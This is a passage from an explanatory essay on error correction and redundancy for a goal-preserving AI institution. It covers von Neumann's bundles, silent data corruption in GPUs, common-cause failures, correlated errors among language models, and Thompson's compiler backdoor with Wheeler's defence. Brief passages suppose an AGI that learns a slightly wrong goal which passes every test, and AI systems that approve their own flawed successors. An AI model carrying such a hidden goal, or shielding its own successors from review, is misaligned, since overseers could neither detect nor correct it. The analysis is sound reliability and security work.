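The boundary between these two cases is at ε = 1/6. Setting η′ equal to η gives the level at which errors settle:

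η₀ = ½ (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

When ε is greater than 1/6, the expression under the square root is negative, so no such level exists. Each layer of voting removes some old errors and adds new ones, and above this threshold it adds more than it removes.

Below the threshold, errors stay under control but do not disappear. A single wire is never more reliable than the last component that set its value, no matter how many votes came before. Von Neumann therefore avoided relying on any single wire.

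1. A bundle of *N* wires carries each signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means 1, and if at most 7% are on, it means 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.
2. The machine performs each logical operation *N* times, on *N* separate components, each taking one wire from every input bundle.
3. A restoring stage then shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups to produce a new bundle of the same size. If the stage uses three-way votes and 7% of the wires are wrong, the votes reduce this to about 1.4%, plus any errors that the voting components add.

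The third step is necessary because errors in two input bundles can add up in the output. Without restoration, a long computation would drift into the range that means neither 0 nor 1. The shuffle keeps wires with a common source out of the same vote because they tend to be wrong together.

For the full calculation, von Neumann used only one kind of component, now called a NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. In this construction, the threshold is a gate failure rate of 1.07%. If each gate fails less often than that, larger bundles make the chance of a malfunction as small as the designer likes, but at higher failure rates the chance stays above some fixed minimum however large the bundles are.

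The table shows the result for gates that fail once in 200 operations. Its figures come from an editor's recalculation, which gives somewhat higher risks than the original lectures.

| Wires in each bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |

Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time. Modern transistors need much less redundancy because they fail far less often than once in 200 operations, the rate he assumed.

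### What reliable computation costs

*AGI and Lock-in* relies on this work for its claim that a computation of *w* operations needs on the order of *w* log *w* operations once error correction is included. To keep the total risk below 1%, each operation must fail with a probability of less than 1% divided by *w*. In the table, every 1,200 or so extra wires make a malfunction ten times rarer, so the bundle has to grow only with the logarithm of *w*.

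A machine that performs 10¹⁸ logical operations a second performs about 3 × 10³⁴ in a billion years and about 3 × 10³⁷ in a trillion. By extrapolation from von Neumann's formula, keeping the total risk of failure to 1% requires bundles of about 42,000 wires for a billion years and about 45,500 for a trillion. Running a thousand times longer therefore takes about 9% more hardware. The bundles are this large because of the assumed failure rate of 1 in 200, but their slow growth does not depend on that rate.

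*Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) gives the history of the result on how much extra hardware is needed. Von Neumann argued informally for the *w* log *w* bound, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it. They also found functions for which the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. But Pippenger proved that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions, so the paper's estimate is, if anything, pessimistic. Under these theorems, the error probability of the final output stays below a fixed level but does not fall to zero, because the last gate can still fail. An institution that wanted more certainty would have to maintain the redundancy up to the point of action, for example by requiring several separate circuits to agree before a motor moves.

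Redundancy requires extra time as well as extra hardware. Pippenger studied formulas built from gates that output the minority value of their three inputs. If each gate works at least 98.4% of the time, a reliable version of a formula needs about twice as many sequential steps. The slowdown approaches zero as the gates become more reliable. Pippenger's method stops working when gates are right less than about 90.4% of the time, and he proved that no method can work for these formulas at 66.7% or below. The threshold therefore depends on the type of gate and the construction, but hardware built from modern transistors is well above it if their faults are random.

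Von Neumann called a constant failure probability for every component "an unrealistic assumption", because the rate may depend on the inputs, on age and on the individual component. He also warned that a machine whose outputs feed back into its own inputs might store a mistake and repeat it. Memory is this kind of machine, since it has to keep reproducing its own contents.

### Memories and machines that repair themselves

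An efficient error-correcting code spreads data over long blocks. Decoding a long block takes many gates, and in a memory built from unreliable parts, each gate may fail during the repair. A more powerful code could therefore introduce more errors than it removes. Von Neumann's bundles avoid this problem, but they need a great deal of extra hardware.

Taylor (1968) solved this problem in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* with low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few bits, however long the block is. Every cycle, small circuits re-estimate each stored bit from a few checks, so the chance that a bit's circuit makes an error does not grow with the size of the memory. Taylor proved that such a memory has a positive storage capacity, similar to Shannon's channel capacity. This means that, with enough redundancy per bit,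 a larger memory can be made as reliable as desired without using more components per stored bit. The Soviet researcher A. V. Kuznetsov strengthened the result in 1973, and engineers now call these devices Taylor–Kuznetsov memories.

Taylor modeled two kinds of fault. In the first model, a component can fail at random on any use and may work correctly the next time. In the second, a component fails permanently, and somebody periodically replaces the failed ones. The second model is closer to how a data center works. Both models assume that components fail independently of each other, and the second also assumes that the supply of good replacements never runs out.

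Von Neumann's and Taylor's machines both depend on fixed wiring that determines which components each one takes input from. The mathematician Péter Gács (1986) asked whether a machine could do without such wiring, and designed a cellular automaton, a row of identical simple machines that each update their state based on their own state and their neighbors' states. At each step, every cell has the same small chance of ending up in the wrong state. The organization that determines which cells do the repairs exists only as patterns in the cells' states, so faults can damage it like any other data.

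In Gács's construction, groups of cells act as larger cells, groups of those act as still larger ones, and so on. Each level repairs damage too widespread for the level below and rebuilds the lower level's organization when a burst of faults destroys it. Gács proved that such an array can carry out arbitrarily long computations reliably if the fault rate per cell is low enough. This is the most encouraging theorem of the group for a long-lived institution, because it shows that the repair system can itself break and be repaired.

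But the theorem assumes that faults are transient. The rule by which each cell updates is part of its hardware, and after a fault the cell goes back to following that rule correctly. In *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, Gács (1989) says there are reasons to believe that many of the same techniques would work for permanent faults, but he does not prove it. He adds that such machines must be massively parallel, because every part of the stored information needs constant maintenance.

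### Irving's argument

In the blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving argues from these theorems that a reasonably small amount of error correction is almost the same as an infinite amount. Irving imagines a transistor that errs 10% of the time. Reducing this to 1%, and then to 0.1%, might take quite a few extra transistors. After that, the error rate falls exponentially as more are added, and errors soon become too rare for anyone ever to detect. A large computer needs a little more correction per part than a small one, but even a very simple computer needs most of that amount.

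This is correct for random hardware faults. The 10% figure is too high for von Neumann's NAND construction and slightly too high for Pippenger's, but real transistors are so much more reliable that the overestimate hardly affects the argument.

Irving then applies the principle to thinking. People correct their errors unevenly, and in many areas too little to get below the threshold, so some mistakes last for decades. An AI that designed itself could correct its reasoning more thoroughly and make practically no errors whenever it wanted to. Irving cautions that defining an error for fuzzy, humanlike intelligence is in general as hard as formally specifying AI. The post's reply is that recognizing a mistake in a thought is often much easier than having the thought, and that error correction can work wherever this is true. For example, a mathematician can check a proof that would have been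 hard to find.

The reply works for proofs and for many factual questions, but it is harder to apply to a goal because, as with Karnofsky's rollbacks, somebody first has to decide what counts as an error. Irving's threshold argument applies only if that decision is already right more often than not.

### What processors do in practice

The theorems describe parts that fail at random. Large computing companies have since measured how their processors fail. The most important failures here are silent data corruptions, in which a processor produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

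Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruptions in 2018. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently computed wrong results. In one case, files kept disappearing from a database. The engineers traced the loss to one processor core, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1⁵² right. The software used such calculations to work out file sizes. When it got a size of 0, it did not write the file, and the machine's logs showed no errors.

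Dixit and colleagues emphasize that these faults are repeatable, unlike a bit flip from a cosmic ray. They are also orders of magnitude more common than simulations of radiation damage had suggested. At Google, Govindaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, called cores with such faults "mercurial" and reported that small changes to a program could greatly affect how reliably it ran. They found a few of these cores per several thousand machines, according to the excerpt in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*.

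The best recent measurements come from AI training at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 million hours of work by GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The researchers found 18 silent corruptions on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure. All 18 came from lasting hardware faults, but even a faulty chip usually gave the right answer. The researchers ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and it went wrong once.

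Testing chips before use misses many defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters in *SDCs in the Wild* and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. Some chips failed only for certain operations and certain ranges of numbers. The number of memory errors the chips corrected was unrelated to these failures, because error-correcting codes protect the memory and the faults were in the circuits that calculate.

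A single fault can also corrupt many values in a regular pattern. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose wrong outputs formed an evenly spaced grid, which they traced to one faulty unit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in individual logic gates, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, and concluded that the errors are "structured rather than independent".

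These measurements contradict the simplest fault model but not its main conclusion. The theorems assume that every component has the same small failure rate. In practice, most chips almost never fail, while a few fail repeatedly. Repeating a calculation on the same chip may therefore repeat the mistake, so the copies have to run on different chips. But operators can find and remove a chip that keeps failing. Lei and colleagues saw 13 corruptions in the first half of their deployment and five in the second, as they took faulty GPUs out of service. Taylor's second model, with permanent faults and regular replacement, fits these results better than von Neumann's, provided that operators can tell which parts to replace.

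### What end-to-end checks catch and miss

Most large systems protect data with end-to-end checks. The sender calculates a short checksum from the data, and the receiver calculates it again and compares the two. The check covers every disk, cable and controller in between, and it is effective against damage in storage. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarizes a study of 1.53 million disk drives in which the storage company NetApp recorded over 400,000 checksum mismatches in 41 months. The disk controllers had missed 30,000 of them, which were found only by scrubbing, a routine pass that reads and checks everything.

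A checksum cannot catch a value that was already wrong when the sender calculated it. Facebook's files went missing this way, because the faulty core calculated that there was nothing to write, which left no data to check. In AI training, a faulty chip can calculate a wrong change to a model's weights. The system then saves the wrong weights with a valid checksum and copies them perfectly, and training may still look normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that when models were trained on defective machines, their overall error on the training text stayed similar while their weights drifted away from the correct ones. This finding does not establish how the drift affects a model's behavior.

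A check also doesn't help if the faulty part performs it. Google found a processor core that consistently made the same encryption mistake, according to a company report quoted in SRE Weekly. When the same core decrypted the result, it reversed its own mistake and returned the original data, but any other machine got gibberish. A backup system that encrypted and tested its files on this core would have passed every test while storing files that no other machine could read.

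Recalculating on a different machine catches both kinds of error, but it requires healthy machines to produce exactly the same bits from the same inputs. This does not happen by default in AI training, because the order of additions in a long sum can vary, which slightly changes the rounding. Zheng and colleagues kept the order constant with almost no loss of speed, and could then find a defective GPU by replaying the same work on a healthy one.

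Full recalculation doubles the computation, so researchers have looked for checks that need less. To check the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, a computer can add up each row of the product, then add up each row of *B* and multiply *A* by those sums. The two results should agree up to rounding. Lei and colleagues combined such checks with calculations that training already repeats, and slowed training by 0.86%. They later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that the checks did not cover.

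Checks that take little compute also tend to miss small errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a different detector by deliberately corrupting the training of a model with about a billion weights. The detector caught 86% of faults that changed 100,000 values, but only 43% of those that changed ten. When a check does detect an error, repeating the last training step can undo the damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) showed this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, using models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

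An institution that wants to preserve a fixed goal can check repairs more easily than one that trains new models, because its file never changes. The founders can calculate the file's checksum at the start and confirm it on many different machines, and the institution can then compare every later repair with it. If a faulty processor writes a wrong value during a repair, the file no longer matches the checksum. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that random damage goes unnoticed is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

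New calculations have no earlier answer to compare with, so the institution has to repeat the important ones on several machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives Meta's estimate that silent corruption affects about one machine in 1,000. Suppose the institution runs one critical calculation a day on randomly chosen machines and acts on the majority answer. Suppose also, pessimistically, that every affected machine gets the calculation wrong and that all the wrong answers agree. With 13 machines, the risk of ever acting on a wrong answer in a trillion years is about 0.06%. For a million calculations a day, 17 machines keep the risk just under 1%. Both figures assume that faulty machines are scattered at random through the fleet. They would not hold if every chip shared a design defect, because all the machines would then give the same wrong answer.

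## Checking whether the copies fail independently

The earlier estimate of the risk of losing all five sites on the same day came from multiplying their separate 0.1% risks. This is valid only if a failure at one site doesn't change the chance of failure at the others. In general, the chance that two sites both fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*.

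Suppose that after each failure, the next site has a 10% chance of failing on the same day. The chance of losing all five is then 0.001 × 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁷ a day, and the expected survival time drops from 2.7 trillion years to about 27,000. An operator who measured each site's failure rate separately would notice nothing unusual, because each site would still fail about once every three years.

Nuclear engineers were among the first to study common-cause failures systematically. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modeling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That same year, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a cable fire that disabled safety systems meant to back each other up. Zio (2025) cites the fire as an example of a common-cause failure. He distinguishes these from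 cascading failures, in which the loss of one component puts more load on the others, as in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. Storage sites can suffer both kinds. When one site goes down, the others must supply the data to rebuild it, and the extra work may expose their weaknesses.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put shared causes into the arithmetic. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each site's failures come from causes that strike every site at once, and that the rest are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, states the assumption plainly: if the common cause occurs, all the components fail. If each of *N* sites fails with probability *q* per day, the daily chance of losing all of them is about

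β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*N*.

Adding sites reduces the independent part of the risk but has no effect on β*q*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.001, as before, and that one site failure in a million has a shared cause that destroys every site. Such an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per day, so it happens about once every 2.7 million years. The table compares this case with full independence.

| Number of sites | Expected survival if all failures are independent | Expected survival if one failure in a million strikes every site |
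|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,700 years | 2,700 years |
| 3 | 2.7 million years | 1.4 million years |
| 4 | 2.7 billion years | 2.7 million years |
| 5 | 2.7 trillion years | 2.7 million years |
| 6 | 2.7 quadrillion years | 2.7 million years |

Adding sites beyond the fourth makes practically no difference. The institution has a 69% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion.

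For the institution to last a trillion years with at most a 1% risk of failure, its daily probability of failure can be no more than 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even with unlimited sites, this requires β to be below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one failure in 36 trillion. The limit is one in 36 billion for a billion years and one in 36 million for a million years.

Engineers can estimate β from operating records, as Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) did for the petroleum industry in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. But no record could confirm a fraction as small as 10⁻¹⁴. If an operator sees *n* failures and none has a shared cause, the 95% upper limit on β is about 3/*n*. Showing that β is below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ would take about 10¹⁴ failures. A million sites that each failed once in a thousand days would take about 300 million years to produce that many. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility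 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

The model is crude because a real shared event may spare a few sites, and its frequency need not depend on how often single sites fail. If an operator made only ordinary failures ten times rarer, β would rise tenfold, but the risk from shared events would stay the same. The more basic requirement is that events capable of destroying every copy happen less than once in 100 trillion years on average.

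### Risks that more copies can reduce, and risks they cannot

Weaker kinds of dependence do much less damage. In an example from Sandberg and Armstrong, a fraction *r* of the copies always survive or disappear together, while the rest are independent. The linked copies then count as one, so the chance of losing all *M* copies is µ^(1 + (1 − *r*)*M*), where µ is the chance of losing a single copy. If half the copies are linked, ten copies are as safe as six independent ones. Even if the institution had to square the number of copies, from six to 36, say, the number would need to grow only as the square of the logarithm of time.

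Copying can make indefinite survival possible only if the risk of losing every copy approaches zero as the number of copies increases, so a shared risk that never falls towards zero rules it out. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice. Some come from outside, and some from the system that manages the copies, which may fail to notice a loss or replace a lost copy with a bad one. For internal risks, they suggest several independent management systems, with a higher-level system to replace any that go wrong. They accept that beyond some point, outside risks and flaws in the arrangement will outweigh the risk of losing every copy by chance, and adding copies will bring no further advantage.

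An institution could still last forever if it kept reducing the common risk fast enough. Its chance of doing so is greater than zero if the common risk, added up over all future days, is finite. A risk that falls in proportion to 1/*t* declines too slowly, but one that halves at regular intervals declines fast enough. If the risk started at 10⁻⁹ per day and halved every million years, the institution would have about a 59% chance of surviving that risk forever. If it halved every 10,000 years, the chance would be 99.5%.

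This may be the most promising answer to the beta-factor problem, and it fits the suggestion in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could gradually become more stable as it gained knowledge and experience. But the institution can learn only from failures that some of its sites survive. If a fault destroys two sites out of six, the institution can study it and remove the cause everywhere. It would have to use testing and analysis to find faults that would destroy all six the first time they appeared, before they occur.

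### Shared failures in storage and in flight

Many archives rely on a few backup copies and occasional checksums. Rosenthal questions whether this is enough, and failure data from Google's storage clusters support the doubt. In 2010, Ford and colleagues analyzed a year of these data and found that about 37% of machine failures came in bursts affecting at least two machines. Models that treated the failures as independent usually overestimated the availability of data by a factor of 100 or more.

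Google's figure is far too high to use as β for distant sites. Machines in one cluster share racks, power and network equipment, and most of the outages were short and destroyed no data. But distant copies can still fail together. In 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a firmware defect that made certain solid-state drives fail permanently after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. An archive that had switched on such drives at all its sites on the same day would have lost all its copies within hours of each other, and regular checks would have found nothing wrong beforehand.

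The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 after both of its units for measuring position and movement failed in the same way. The units were identical, one active and one a backup, and both ran software written for the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight a value related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number that fits in the 16-bit signed integer the software used to store it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

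The official inquiry found that the designers had mainly considered random hardware faults. For such faults, it makes sense for a unit to shut itself down and hand over to the backup, which would probably have protected the rocket against a broken sensor or a loose connection. The fault on Ariane 5 was in the software, so both units reacted to the same input in the same way and the backup gave no protection.

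### Separately written programs

An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which different teams write the software for each unit from the same specification and the system acts on the majority output. The method works very well if the programs fail independently, because a mistake in one then rarely coincides with a mistake in another.

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified missile-defense problem. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

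Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis all the shared faults appeared at both universities. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

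The students had worked separately, so they could not have copied these mistakes from each other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They conclude that the method may be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, not that it is useless.

Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs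 calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Writing the programs in different languages did not make their failures independent. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

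Voting still helped a lot. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. The mistakes that remained after voting removed the unusual ones were those that several programs shared. This is good enough for many engineering purposes, but a trillion-year guarantee needs shared mistakes to be almost nonexistent.

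### Language models that make the same mistakes

An institution that uses AI systems to check each other needs to know whether they make the same errors of judgment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Because more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, the total number of shared mistakes isn't necessarily growing.

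Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' errors in forecasting 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

When models make similar errors, a panel of them provides fewer independent opinions than it has members. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software and estimated that they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. A standard formula gives the effective number as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between them. Here the correlation was about 0.52, so even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

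Results from actual votes are consistent with models making correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs from 12 models produced less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and no combination beat the best single model.

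Shared errors are one reason for these disappointing votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found another, which is that weaker models often outvote a stronger one. When Chen matched models for quality, three different models did better than three answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points on average.

Chen also measured how often all the models fail on the same question. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study were wrong on 17, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3% to 8.1%). Some of these could be errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right, perhaps because some model will usually guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten.

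To explain these results, Chen uses a formula much like the beta-factor model. Suppose that a fraction π of questions defeat every model, and that each model independently gets a fraction α₀ of the others wrong. The chance that all *m* models are wrong is

π + (1 − π)α₀^*m*.

As the number of models increases, this falls towards π but never below it.

Measuring how often pairs of copies fail together is not enough to determine π. Suppose three copies each fail half the time. If they are independent, all three fail together in one case out of eight. Now suppose the first two are independent, and the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. Any two copies are still independent of each other, but all three fail together in one case out of four. An institution that tested its copies two at a time could therefore miss a serious shared risk.

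Choosing models that differ more helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by testing how well a compression program could exploit similarities between their outputs. It then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, using a scale on which zero is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so greater variety went with about half as much shared failure, but even the most different pairs were above chance.

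*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the institution could deal with "effectively random" changes in values by asking many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. This should work for changes that affect one system at a time. But systems with only slightly different backgrounds would probably be at least as alike as the models in these studies, most of which come from competing companies. If the systems all misread a new situation in the same way, the majority would be wrong.

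### Identical or diverse copies

Identical copies are easy to check, because if any bit differs, at least one copy has changed. But they also share every defect in the original, so if one copy makes a bad decision, every other copy given the same input and run in the same way will make it too.

Diverse copies share fewer defects but are harder to compare. Two AI systems trained separately have completely different weights even if they behave almost identically, so comparing checksums can't show whether they have the same goal. The institution has to compare their decisions instead, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs had appeared to disagree because they did the same arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer a function that treated nearly equal numbers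 as equal. Judging whether two decisions serve a constitution equally well would be much harder than comparing numbers.

Some existing systems respond to a disagreement without deciding which version is right. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two programs on different processors. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. An institution could similarly postpone any decision on which its AI systems disagree, if it has a safe option while it waits. But this does not catch mistakes on which all the systems agree.

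For storage, an institution can get most of the advantages of both approaches by keeping identical copies of a file on different equipment. Sites can use different drives, operating systems, power supplies and checking software and still compare their files exactly. *Surviving Internet Catastrophes* proposes a backup service that places copies on computers that don't share the same software vulnerabilities, so that a single computer worm is unlikely to destroy them all. Separate teams could also each write their own version of the program that calculates the checksum. Every correct version must give the same answer for the same file, so mistakes are easier to find than in a missile-defense program.

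This arrangement protects the file against defects in the storage system, but not against a defect in the file itself, such as a goal the founders specified badly.

### Shared causes that distant copies do not remove

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that large shared failures are rare and usually noticeable, so an institution can guard against them by keeping distant copies and "replacing one at a time when something happens to it".

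Keeping copies at separate sites protects well against earthquakes, fires, floods and local power cuts. These affect a limited area and people notice them, so the institution can restore the damaged site from the others. It also works when an operator accidentally deletes one copy, as long as the deletion does not spread automatically to the rest.

Replacing copies one at a time works only if they fail at different times, so the reply does not cover a hidden software defect that they all share. The solid-state drives that failed after 32,768 hours gave no warning, and their location made no difference. Such a defect may be rare, but if every site has it, it can destroy all the copies at about the same time.

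A faulty update can spread everywhere before anyone can stop it, even when the fault is obvious. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes were obvious within minutes, but by then the update had spread. The affected organizations could recover because their disks were intact and other computers still worked. An update that overwrote the stored data at every site would have left nothing to recover. An attacker could cause the same damage deliberately.

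An institution can reduce this risk by updating one site at a time and waiting before it moves to the next. If the fault appears during the wait, the institution loses one site and restores it from the others. Offline copies, such as glass plates in a vault, give further protection because an update cannot reach them. But a fault can stay hidden until every site has the update. One update a month would add up to 12 trillion updates in a trillion years. To keep the total risk below 1%, each update's chance of destroying every copy despite these precautions would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

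The institution could instead stop updating its software. This would prevent new defects, and years of use would reveal many of the old ones, but some could stay hidden for an extremely long time. Many current operating systems, for example, count time in seconds with a 64-bit signed integer, which will overflow after about 292 billion years. If every site used the same unmodified clock, the count would overflow at all of them at the same moment, less than a third of the way through the trillion years. Programmers know about this limit and could easily fix it, but they could not prepare like this for a defect that nobody had found.

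## Checking whether the correction machinery can be trusted

Coding theory's guarantees about recovering data apply to a decoder that returns the codeword closest to its input. A decoder that returns a different codeword can corrupt an undamaged file, however far apart the code's codewords are.

Random faults in the decoder are manageable, as von Neumann and his successors showed. A systematic fault is more dangerous, because the correction machinery can overwrite every copy with the same error. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of each bit at each of six sites and repairs them daily against a reference copy. If the reference copy is wrong, the next repair makes all 42 copies wrong. Later repairs protect the wrong version from random damage as well as they would have protected the right one. Frequent repair makes random flips far less dangerous, but it leaves less time to notice a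 wrong reference copy before its error spreads.

The trillion-year argument therefore depends on the correction machinery following its stated rule, using the right reference and reporting its results correctly. The earlier calculations leave out this assumption.

### How a wrong goal can pass every check

The founders may store the wrong goal to begin with. If they train an AGI to enforce a constitution, it might learn a slightly different goal that leads to the same answers in all their tests. They would then calculate a checksum from the flawed weights, and every later comparison would succeed. More copies can't reveal the mistake, because they contain the same flawed weights.

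A wrong change can also enter later, through an authorized update. When an institution deliberately changes a file, it has to change the reference checksum too, so the checks that would have rejected a wrong change now protect it.

Reversing a bad update may not remove its effects. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. An attacker adds harmful, self-copying code to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If developers use version 2 to translate version 3, the new executable may still contain the harmful code even though its source is clean. A reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will not find it. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends examining every change. An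 institution whose AI systems test and approve their own successors would face a similar risk, since one bad generation could approve another before anyone replaced it.

Formation Research sees disrupting the correction process as a possible way to counter bad lock-in, for example by adding random noise to an AI's weights or building in regular restarts. The group accepts that the noise would probably make the system less capable in general.

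### Thompson's compiler

The correction machinery can also misreport what it has done. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He explained how to hide a flaw in a compiler for the programming language C. The compiler was itself written in C, so each version translated the source code of the next.

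1. Thompson adds code that recognizes the Unix login program and translates it incorrectly, so that it accepts a password he knows as well as the user's own.
2. He adds more code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new executable.
3. He translates the modified source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both additions from the source.

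From then on, the source looks clean, but the compiler puts both additions back whenever somebody uses it to translate that source.

This works because a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson gives a harmless example. To make the compiler read "\v" as a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write in the source that the symbol stands for character number 11. Once a compiler with this rule is in use, the programmer can replace the number in the source with "\v" itself. The number 11 is then only in the executable, which passes it on to every later version.

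According to Wheeler, Thompson successfully used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. He had also altered the group's disassembler, a tool for inspecting executables, to hide the attack. Thompson warned that similar flaws would be even harder to find at lower levels, such as a processor's built-in instructions.

Error correction would not have helped the group, because the flaw was part of the file that the checks protected. Their disks could have stored the compiler perfectly, and every copy could have matched its checksum and still contained the flaw.

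### Wheeler's second compiler

The best-developed defense is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out its assumptions and gave a formal proof. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source code, and the method has three steps.

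1. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler. The result, called stage 1, is a working compiler.
2. The tester uses stage 1 to translate the same source again, which produces stage 2.
3. The tester compares stage 2 with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will usually differ greatly from the suspect executable, because two compilers rarely generate the same code. But if the suspect executable contains nothing hidden, both programs implement the same source code, so they should produce identical output when they compile it. If the final outputs differ, either the suspect executable contains something its source does not, or one of the method's assumptions is false.

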